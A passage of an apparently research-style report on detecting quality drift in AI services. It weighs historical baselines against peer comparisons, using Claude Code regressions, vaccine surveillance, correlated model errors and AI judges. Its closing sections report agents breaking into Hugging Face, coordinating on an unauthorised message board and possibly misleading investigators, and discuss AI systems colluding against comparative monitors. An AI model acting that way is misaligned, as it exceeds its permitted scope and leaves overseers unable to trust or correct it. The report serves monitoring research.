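One commenter wanted MarginLab to measure drift in the test itself by running it on an openly available model alongside Claude Code, with that model serving as a frozen reference. Another proposed running the test separately through the subscription, the public API and Amazon's platform. If the score fell only on the subscription, the likely cause would be the harness or the subscription's settings. Without such a breakdown, the January alarm remains unexplained.

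### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in early 2026. This time the cause was in the product's harness, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which names three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
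- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. It removed the line on 20 April.

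A comparison with the past did detect the effect of lower effort. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company decided the trade was worth making. Many users disagreed after trying it. More tasks or a better peer would not have prevented this mistake, because people still have to decide how much quality to give up for speed after a baseline has measured the loss.

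The idle-session bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never produces. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week. Idle sessions are ordinary for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he does more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A historical record made only from fresh sessions does not measure how the product behaves in old ones.

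Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it used a wider set of evaluations and removed prompt lines one at a time (ablation). One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Comparing the two models with each other would have hidden this loss, because both were running with the faulty prompt. The ablation revealed it by comparing each model's results with and without the suspect line, with nothing else changed.

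A different peer did help to locate the fault. Developers can send requests to Claude through Anthropic's API without using Claude Code, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected. That pointed to Claude Code's own software or settings. In 2025 the evidence had instead pointed to Anthropic's API, which was faulty while the same models ran almost normally on other companies' platforms.

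MarginLab's tracker raised no alarm at the height of the complaints. On 6 April, Hacker News user StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that it was reporting "Nominal". Lower effort and the idle-session bug were both active by then. A slight loss from lower effort could easily have stayed under the monthly threshold of 2.5 points, and a benchmark task that finishes without a long pause would not trigger the bug. The later prompt change would have been just as hard to detect, because it lasted at most five daily runs, over which the score would have to move by about 6 points to stand out.

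Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have instead of an internal one. It will also run longer trials of changes that might make Claude less capable, and release them gradually.

### Two disputed comparisons by outsiders

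While Anthropic was investigating, some users tried to measure the decline themselves. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) describes two attempts that attracted wide attention, both using historical baselines.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She reported that from February onwards Claude reasoned less, stopped early more often and began editing files before studying them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion, saying that a February update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface without reducing it. If so, some of the apparent loss of reasoning came from a change in what her records showed. But he also confirmed that in February Anthropic had changed how Claude decides how much to reason, and that in March it had lowered the default effort.

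Laurenzo correctly concluded from her logs that the product had got worse, although the timing doesn't quite fit. She dated the decline to February, but the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic later identified was on 4 March. Her measurements of Claude's actions are harder to dismiss than her estimates of its reasoning, because hiding the reasoning would not by itself make Claude edit a file sooner. Her own work may also have changed over those months, and a log of one group's sessions can't rule that out.

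The other attempt was much weaker. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier test had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference seemed to come from one result that nobody had repeated. The 15-point fall was therefore mainly due to the change in tasks.

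### User complaints as a signal

Users noticed the sycophantic update and both sets of Claude faults after the companies' tests had failed to stop them. Anthropic says it could find and fix the 2026 faults because people sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. Complaints can reveal faults that a benchmark misses, because users try things the testers never thought of, such as returning to a session the next morning.

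Complaints led to action fastest when a fault affected everyone. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within about three days of starting the rollout. In August 2025, when less than 1% of requests were being misrouted, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation, and it did not open an investigation until late August. In 2026 it began looking into reports in early March but didn't finish removing the causes until 20 April. The causes were three changes that had affected different groups of users at different times, so users with serious problems were arguing with others who had noticed none.

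The number of complaints is also an unreliable measure of quality. It can grow because people's standards rise, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggested, or because of news and company policy. In late March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster during busy hours and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. VentureBeat suggests this made people more willing to believe that Anthropic had changed other things too. Viral posts saying Claude had got worse then gave users an explanation for any poor results.

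One developer of a consumer AI product described this problem in the frontpage copy of the January discussion. He said that heavy users always claim the model is getting worse, even when all his statistics show otherwise. Several times he had announced an improvement before it went live, and users immediately praised the return of the missing quality. This is one person's recollection, but it is informative because the users were judging a product that had not changed. He added that he does sometimes break the harness by accident, and that the constant complaints make those faults take longer to find.

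These cases also don't show how often complaints are right, because the companies wrote postmortems after finding real faults, and complaints that lead nowhere rarely get one. Privacy rules make it harder to tell which complaints are right, since Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. The most useful complaint includes an example that somebody else can run. An engineer can then test the user's impression against both baselines by running the example on the current version, the previous version and the same model outside the product.

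## Which design does better where both have been tested on known answers?

No published study appears to have tested both baselines on AI systems where the right answer was already known. To find out which detects faults better, a tester would have to plant faults of known size in some systems, leave others alone, and count how often each baseline was right.

Some studies come close to testing both designs on known answers. Kaplan and Chauvin and colleagues planted known changes in models, but compared each model only with other versions of itself. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) injected four kinds of fault into simulated workflows of AI agents, including drift away from the assigned goal and sudden jumps in tool use. It tested a new alarm rule against three others, including fixed limits and moving averages, none of which used a comparison with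 peers.

Medicine has direct tests of both designs. When people fall ill after a vaccination, regulators have to judge whether the illness is more common than it would have been without the vaccine. They can compare its rate with the rate in earlier years, in unvaccinated people in the same season, or in other periods of the same patients' lives.

### Scoring a design with known answers

Epidemiologists score these designs using two kinds of control. A negative control is an outcome that a vaccine can't plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Any alarm about it is false, so the share of negative controls that set off an alarm is the design's false-alarm rate. A positive control is an outcome that the vaccine does cause, and the share of these that a design flags is the design's power.

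Real positive controls are scarce. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, explain that few vaccine side effects are well established and that nobody knows their exact size. Doctors also take precautions against known side effects, which hides them in the records. Schuemie and colleagues therefore calculated artificial positive controls from 93 real negative ones. If a design estimated a relative risk of 1.1 for a bruised toe, whose true value was 1, they assumed it would estimate 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65 for an outcome with a true relative risk of 1.5. They did the same for true relative risks of 2 and 4. This method assumes that a design's bias is the same for large and small effects, so the results on missed effects are less certain than those on false alarms.

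### The vaccine test

Schuemie and colleagues applied 25 variants of four designs to six groups of vaccines, using four US databases of insurance claims or health records. They used each design to test whether an outcome was unusually common in the 28 days after vaccination.

| Design | What it compares those 28 days with | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Historical comparator | The rate of the outcome in the same database a year earlier | 8 |
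| Concurrent cohort | People in the same season who had not had the vaccine | 10 |
| Case-control | Nothing directly: it asks whether people with the outcome were more often recently vaccinated than people without it | 2 |
| Self-controlled | Other periods in the same person's record | 5 |

The example of a bruised toe after the 2009 swine flu vaccine shows how far the designs can disagree. In the year before, the database recorded 0.29 cases per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, 3.4 cases would be expected within 28 days of 156,467 vaccinations, but there were 14. The historical design therefore gave a relative risk of 4.08, a clear warning signal.

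The self-controlled case series included only people who had bruised a toe and examined when it happened. Among those vaccinated, 14 cases fell within the 28 days and 116 in the rest of the nine-month study. After adjustment for age and season, the relative risk was 1.07, which did not raise an alarm.

The historical design seems to have gone wrong because vaccinated people had more recorded bruised toes than the historical rate predicted, even outside the 28 days. Their 116 cases in that period amount to roughly 1.3 per 1,000 person-years, about four times the historical rate. The vaccine was not the cause, so either vaccinated people differed from the general population of the year before, or clinics had begun to record more bruised toes.

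### False alarms

Across all 93 negative controls, most designs produced too many false alarms. The historical and case-control designs usually overestimated the risk. Schuemie and colleagues suspect that vaccinated people were more prone to illness of every kind, and that adjusting for age and sex did not correct for this.

The concurrent comparison could err in either direction, depending on when researchers started counting for the unvaccinated group. If they started from a doctor's visit, that group was probably sicker than usual, which made the vaccine look safer than it was. If they started from a random day, the group was probably healthier or less likely to see a doctor, which made the vaccine look more harmful than it was. Some bias remained even after researchers matched the groups on every characteristic in the data. The self-controlled designs had the least bias.

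Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, give exact false-alarm rates for the swine flu vaccine in one database. They ran the analysis monthly for nine months and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Correction | Historical comparator | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated testing | 18.3% | 2.2% |
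| For bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With 93 controls, a difference of one percentage point is a single outcome, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little. The 28.0% does matter, especially since this historical design had already adjusted for age and sex and used only people who had recently visited a doctor.

The correction for repeated testing raises the threshold because nine looks at the data give chance nine opportunities. The correction for bias, called empirical calibration, uses the negative controls. The analyst measures how far the design's estimates for them were from the truth, then judges each new estimate by

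z = (β − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Here β is the logarithm of the estimated relative risk and *s* is its ordinary standard error, while μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the design's bias, estimated from the negative controls. For the bruised toe, β is 1.41 and *s* is about 0.27, so *z* is 5.2 without calibration. If the bias had averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, calibration would reduce *z* to 1.5, below the 1.64 needed for an alarm.

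Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested the historical design more widely in the same project. Without calibration, it flagged between 20% and 100% of the negative controls, depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments. It missed at most 20% of the positive controls. Adjustments to the comparison group had unpredictable effects. Counting only from a visit to a doctor cut the false alarm rate for the swine flu vaccine from 100% to 50% in one database but raised it from 50% to 80% in another.

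A historical baseline can also hide a real signal. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a self-controlled analysis detected seizures after flu vaccination in the 2014–15 season but a historical comparison did not. One possible reason was that the historical rate already included seizures caused by the previous season's vaccine.

### Time to detection

Schuemie and colleagues also measured how many months of data each design needed to detect half of the positive controls, after calibration had brought the false-alarm rates to about 5%. They had planned to use a threshold of 80%, but almost no design detected that many within the study period.

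The self-controlled case series was fastest in most situations and best at detecting small effects. The historical comparator was fastest for large effects, such as a fourfold risk, and in some other cases, such as seasonal flu vaccines. Its expected rate comes from a whole database, so that rate adds little noise, and a large enough effect is detectable despite the bias. No design could reliably detect very small effects while keeping false alarms at 5%.

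Li and colleagues found that historical comparisons became sensitive enough within one or two months for seasonal flu vaccines, but took up to nine months for vaccines with slower uptake. Many early estimates were exaggerated and unstable.

In earlier simulations, the concurrent cohort had the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest power. Schuemie and colleagues think it did worse on real data because real groups differ in ways the simulations left out. For the same reason, an AI experiment with simulated peers could overstate how well the comparative baseline works.

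### Two ways of using the past

The self-controlled case series also uses past data, so these results do not rule out every historical baseline. It compares people with themselves, whereas the historical comparator compares them with a different population in a different year. An AI system's historical baseline follows the same subject, as the self-controlled case series does, but anything else that changed between the two periods can distort the comparison, as with the historical comparator.

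The case series also has an advantage that an AI system's own record usually lacks. People get vaccinated on different dates, so a bad week in November falls after vaccination for some and before it for others. The 28 days also end, leaving a later period for comparison. If a company updates its model for all users on the same day and never reverses the update, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that happens from that day on. Updating groups of users on different dates would restore much of the advantage.

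Even the self-controlled design does less well in other tests. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested it on known side effects of common antibiotics. In one database it detected 73% of the positive controls but raised false alarms on 32% of the negative ones. One difficulty is that the infection itself may cause what looks like a side effect. Comparing the antibiotic with other drugs for similar conditions partly solved this problem, but the design then detected fewer of the real side effects. Difference in differences involves the same trade-off.

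### Historical and randomised controls in trials

*Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) collected clinical trials of six therapies that had been tested with both designs. The therapy came out better in 44 of the 56 trials (79%) that compared treated patients with earlier ones, but in only 10 of the 50 (20%) that randomly assigned patients to the therapy or a control group.

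Some of the randomised trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, so 20% may not be the correct figure. But a gap of 59 points on the same therapies is hard to explain without a strong bias in the historical comparisons. In a later study of children's cancer trials, *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) compared how control groups fared with what researchers had predicted when planning the trials. They concluded that historically controlled studies favour the new treatment. This bias would arise if ordinary care improves over time, because a new treatment would then look good next to old records even if it added nothing.

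The better control groups in these trials were both concurrent and randomised. Rival AI models are only concurrent, so the trials do not support comparing an AI system with its rivals. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* separated the effects of concurrency and randomisation by building artificial non-randomised studies from the data of two large randomised trials. Historical controls gave a consistent bias, and its direction depended on how the mix of patients was changing. Both historical and concurrent controls added enough variability to the results to produce false findings of benefit or harm. None of four statistical adjustments solved the problem, and one, logistic regression, made the bias worse on average.

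The closest AI equivalent of a randomised trial is an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on its sycophantic update. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the company can still measure the wrong thing.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The early months of the pandemic were a shock to many copies of one AI system. The Epic Sepsis Model warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

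| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling routine operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. But this can't explain all of it. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a rate of only 14%.

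A historical baseline would have raised an alarm at most of the larger hospitals. Comparing those hospitals with each other would have shown little wrong at any of them, because their alert rates generally rose together. The smaller hospitals varied more, so some could have looked faulty only because their patients had changed less. Wong and colleagues aligned the hospitals by the date of their first case, but in a comparison by calendar date, a hospital that the virus reached early would also have looked abnormal until the others caught up.

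The comparison would have correctly shown that no single hospital's copy had broken. It would also have given nobody a reason to act, even though nurses at the University of Michigan were reporting too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

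### What carries over to AI services

Seasons affect AI services as well as hospitals. If many of a chatbot's users are students, its requests in July will differ from those in May, so its record from May may be a poor baseline for July. Comparing it with peer systems helps only if their users change in the same way.

Measurement also changes in both fields. The historical vaccine comparison was sensitive to changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, so some variants dropped any outcome whose overall rate had changed by more than 50%. With AI, the judge may change. Chen and colleagues suggest re-rating old answers, and *Who Drifted* (2026) makes this a routine check. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one answer from a fixed set that people have already scored.

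The concurrent vaccine comparison shows the risk in choosing peers, because a simple decision about dates reversed the direction of its bias. Comparing two AI products through their users' logs carries a similar risk, because if people take their hardest problems to one product, it will look worse. Record-keeping also matters. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* found large differences between health records and insurance claims even when each illness was defined identically. Two AI providers could likewise report different failure rates because one counts timed-out requests as failures and the other does not.

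The greatest difference from epidemiology is that testers can re-run an AI version. Epidemiologists need comparison groups because the same person can't go through the same month both with and without a vaccine. Testers can run the old and new versions side by side, which removes differences in users, season and judge without needing a rival system for comparison.

Such a re-run is not always exact, because rounding errors vary with server load and hardware. Chauvin and colleagues cite a proposed fix in the serving software, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that customers of a hosted model usually can't control its numerical precision.

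Re-running also makes the missing AI experiment feasible. A tester could serve several open models for some months, leaving most of them unchanged as negative controls and planting faults of known size in the others. The planted faults would be real positive controls, which Schuemie and colleagues did not have. The tester could also create two kinds of shared disturbance, making the judge stricter in some weeks and planting the same fault in several models in other weeks, and count each baseline's false alarms and missed faults under both.

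## When do correlated failures among peers hide a problem?

Comparing a monitored system with its peers removes the effect of whatever they have in common. This prevents a false alarm when they all face a stricter judge, but it also hides a fault they all share. The scores alone don't distinguish a stricter judge from a shared fault.

### How much of a shared fault disappears

Suppose a fault changes the monitored system's score by *d*, and a share *p* of its peers has the same fault to the same degree. The peers' average changes by *pd*, so the difference in differences is

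d − pd = d(1 − p).

Compared with the peer average, a 6-point fall looks like a 3-point fall if half of the peers share the fault. The difference disappears if all of them share it, as with the two Claude models that ran under the same faulty prompt in April 2026.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the monitored system falls from 55% to 45%. It has five peers, and every system attempts 350 fresh tasks a week.

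| Peers with the same fault | Measured fall | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 78% |
| 1 | 8 points | 62% |
| 2 | 6 points | 43% |
| 3 | 4 points | 25% |
| 4 | 2 points | 12% |
| 5 | 0 points | 5% |

With three faulty peers, the monitor misses the fall three times out of four. With five, it raises an alarm only as often as it would if nothing had happened.

Comparing with the median peer instead of the average helps only a little. If the scores were very precise, the median would not be affected by a fault that fewer than half of the peers had. But in this example, chance variation in each peer's weekly change has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If two of the five peers are faulty, the median is usually the lowest of the three healthy ones, which is about 3 points too low, compared with 4 points for the average. With three faulty peers, the median hides about 7 of the 10 points,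 and the average hides 6.

Subtracting only a fraction *w* of the peers' change shrinks a common shock and a shared fault by the same factor. A shock of size *c* leaves c(1 − w) in the result, and a fault of size *d* that every peer shares leaves d(1 − w), so no choice of *w* can remove the shock and keep the fault.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Shared faults are a real concern because models from different companies fail in related ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the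 time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models can agree more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that agreement depends on what the models have in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often.

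More accurate models also agreed more often, especially on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. This is a problem for anyone monitoring a leading model, because its most natural peers are other very accurate models.

Models from different companies may also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but a tester who used both as peers might in effect be counting one model twice.

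Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when two models agree only as much as their accuracy would lead one to expect. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. Question difficulty did little to explain the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

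The models in both studies are now more than a year old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a later test on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A monitor with no answer key may treat the majority's answer as correct. On at least 6.2% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong, so such a monitor would have recorded a correct answer as a mistake.

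### Independently written programs

Engineers have compared programs with one another as a safety check for decades. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs helped control the wing's slats and flaps. The aircraft compared their outputs continuously and disconnected the system if they differed too much. This comparison catches a fault in one program, but not a fault that makes both wrong in the same way.

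Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other, and ran every version on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

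Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one considered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame this mistake on a poor understanding of geometry and rule out the specification as its cause. They also warn that their result comes from a single small application and may not extend to others. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

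Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

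Using a different tool made little difference to whether programs failed the same tests. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, the two failed exactly the same tests in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Many programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Comparing outputs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not a mistake that two of them share.

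### How many independent peers are there?

Statisticians express this kind of overlap as an effective number of independent sources. If *n* peers have errors with the same variance *v*, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, then the average error has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the errors were independent, it would be v/n. The *n* peers are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This number stays below 1/r however many peers the tester adds.

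In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the figure for an unlimited number of models with that correlation.

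Some of this correlation comes from surprising outcomes rather than shared faults. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If three excellent forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all of them are wrong by 0.8. Such surprises probably don't explain the whole correlation, because Spiro quotes typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds, who face surprises too. But those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

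Two other studies allow the same calculation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models roughly estimate unknown quantities. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates logically to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

| Study | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
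|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | About 0.65, with extreme values limited | 1.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The table doesn't show that Kohli's models are more independent than Spiro's, because the tasks and the ways of measuring errors differ. There is also little sign that newer models are more independent. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96, though only across 34 numbers in a narrow statistical task.

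Choosing peers from different families may not help much either. Among the 15 small models, pairs from the same family were not detectably more alike than other pairs. Kim and colleagues did find that same-family pairs were more alike, perhaps because they had far more models and could detect smaller differences.

### Shared errors and shared changes

These correlations are measured across questions, but a monitor needs to know whether the systems' scores change together over time. Two models could fail the same tasks every week, so that their errors correlate perfectly, until a bad system prompt lowers one model's score by 6 points and does not affect the other's. Difference in differences subtracts each system's usual score, which already reflects the mistakes it makes every week. Conversely, two models that fail on different tasks could both lose 6 points in the same week if their companies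 install the same faulty serving software.

Shared errors are therefore only indirect evidence about shared changes. Models with similar training may well respond alike to a new kind of request, but none of these studies measured that, so a correlation of 0.77 across forecasting questions can't be used directly in a formula for weekly scores.

Measuring shared changes would require weekly scores for several live systems on the same tasks over a long period. Testing a frozen reference alongside them would help separate shared faults from common shocks. The tester would subtract the reference's weekly change from each live system's change, then correlate the remainders. DailyBench's frequent tests of five models had roughly the right form, but they stopped after 40 days. Even with a year of weekly changes, two unrelated systems could easily show a correlation of 0.25 or -0.25 by chance.

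Subtracting the same reference scores from every system can also create a false correlation, because any random error in those scores affects all the results. With 350 separate tasks for each model, two unrelated live systems would appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Giving each live system its own batch of reference runs avoids this.

Correlation among peers' changes could decide whether peers are worth using at all. In the earlier example, four peers were enough to improve on the system's own past when each peer's own changes were typically 4 points and independent. If those changes correlated with each other at 0.4, but not with the monitored system's changes, the tester would need ten peers. At a correlation of 0.77, no number of peers would be enough, because the part of the change that they share doesn't average out and would be larger than the common shock they are supposed to remove.

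If the peers' changes also correlate with the monitored system's, the comparison becomes more precise because the shared changes cancel out. But some of those changes may be faults, which the comparison would then hide.

### A judge with the same fault

An AI judge that shares an assistant's error can hide it in both the historical and the peer comparison. Suppose an update causes a medical assistant to give wrong information about a drug, and the judge makes the same error. The judge will mark the new answers as correct, so the assistant's score won't fall relative to its past scores or its peers' scores.

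Kim and colleagues used models as judges, marking other models against each judge's answers instead of the real answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks when they correctly answered questions the judge had got wrong.

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine language models judged whether free-text answers were correct without seeing an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

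A panel of judges reduces this problem only if their errors differ. In one dataset, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when unanimous, the panel was right only 91% of the time, so a tester who treats unanimity as proof will miss faults that the whole panel shares.

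### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that similar incidents involving models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May report in which METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and information for that report.

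The list of 44 incidents shows that rival systems can have the same kind of fault, though not all of the incidents were break-ins and the list doesn't show how often each company's models misbehave. If each company had checked only whether its own model was unusual compared with its rivals' models, all of them might have concluded that it wasn't.

The Hugging Face attack shows how the same problem can arise within one company's fleet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Newsbeast reports that 688 of them, or about 57%, joined the attack.

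Suppose a monitor had recorded a 1 for each agent that joined and a 0 for each one that didn't. The fleet's average would have been 0.57, which is 0.43 away from the agents that joined and 0.57 away from those that didn't. A rule that flags departures from the majority would therefore have flagged the agents that didn't join.

Few of the roughly 500 abstainers seem to have refused on principle. Newsbeast reports that many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their test, and that all but a few of them joined anyway. Most of the other abstainers presumably never faced the choice. A safety team would most want to preserve the behaviour of the few agents that recognised the problem and refused, but the majority rule would have flagged them as faulty.

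The timing of a comparison also matters. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that more than 50 agents found the message board within hours and about 1,200 used it over the following days. Comparing agents with their peers in the first hours might have picked out the board's users as unusual, but by the end using it was common. A historical baseline would also have needed to start early, because agents had already begun leaving each other messages during training runs in May. A baseline recorded in June could have treated this as normal.

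These agents were in contact, so the attack involved deliberate coordination as well as a shared weakness. A majority rule fails whether agents coordinate or share a weakness. A fixed limit, such as a ban on entering outside systems, would apply no matter how many agents broke it.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had too much material to read themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

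## Can the systems being compared collude or manipulate their baselines?

Shared training or a shared faulty update can make a comparison unreliable without anyone intending it. In collusion, the participants deliberately hold back or cover for one another because the comparison gives them an incentive to do so. Developers or the AI systems themselves could collude, for different reasons.

Customers consult rankings when they choose a model, and a regulator could judge each company's safety record against its rivals'. Testing and safety work cost money, so companies that only had to match one another could all save by doing less. An AI system has no such interest by default and would need a reason to care about the comparison, such as training that rewarded it for outscoring other systems.

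Participants can collude tacitly, without an agreement, if each holds back only because it expects the others to do the same. An investigator will then find no messages. It can also be unclear whether the developers or their systems are colluding. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which competing firms never need to speak to each other because one seller supplies them all with agents that are good at keeping prices high.

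### Tournaments and yardsticks

Economists have studied collusion of this kind for decades because employers and regulators also use comparative baselines. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed pay based on workers' rank instead of their output. Suppose the better of two salespeople earns $60,000 and the other $40,000. If working an extra hour raises a salesperson's chance of winning by one percentage point, it adds $200 to their expected pay. Lazear and Rosen showed that when workers care only about their average pay, rank-based wages can lead to the same efficient result as pay based on individual output. The employer only has to know who sold more, and a bad market that hurts both equally doesn't change the winner.

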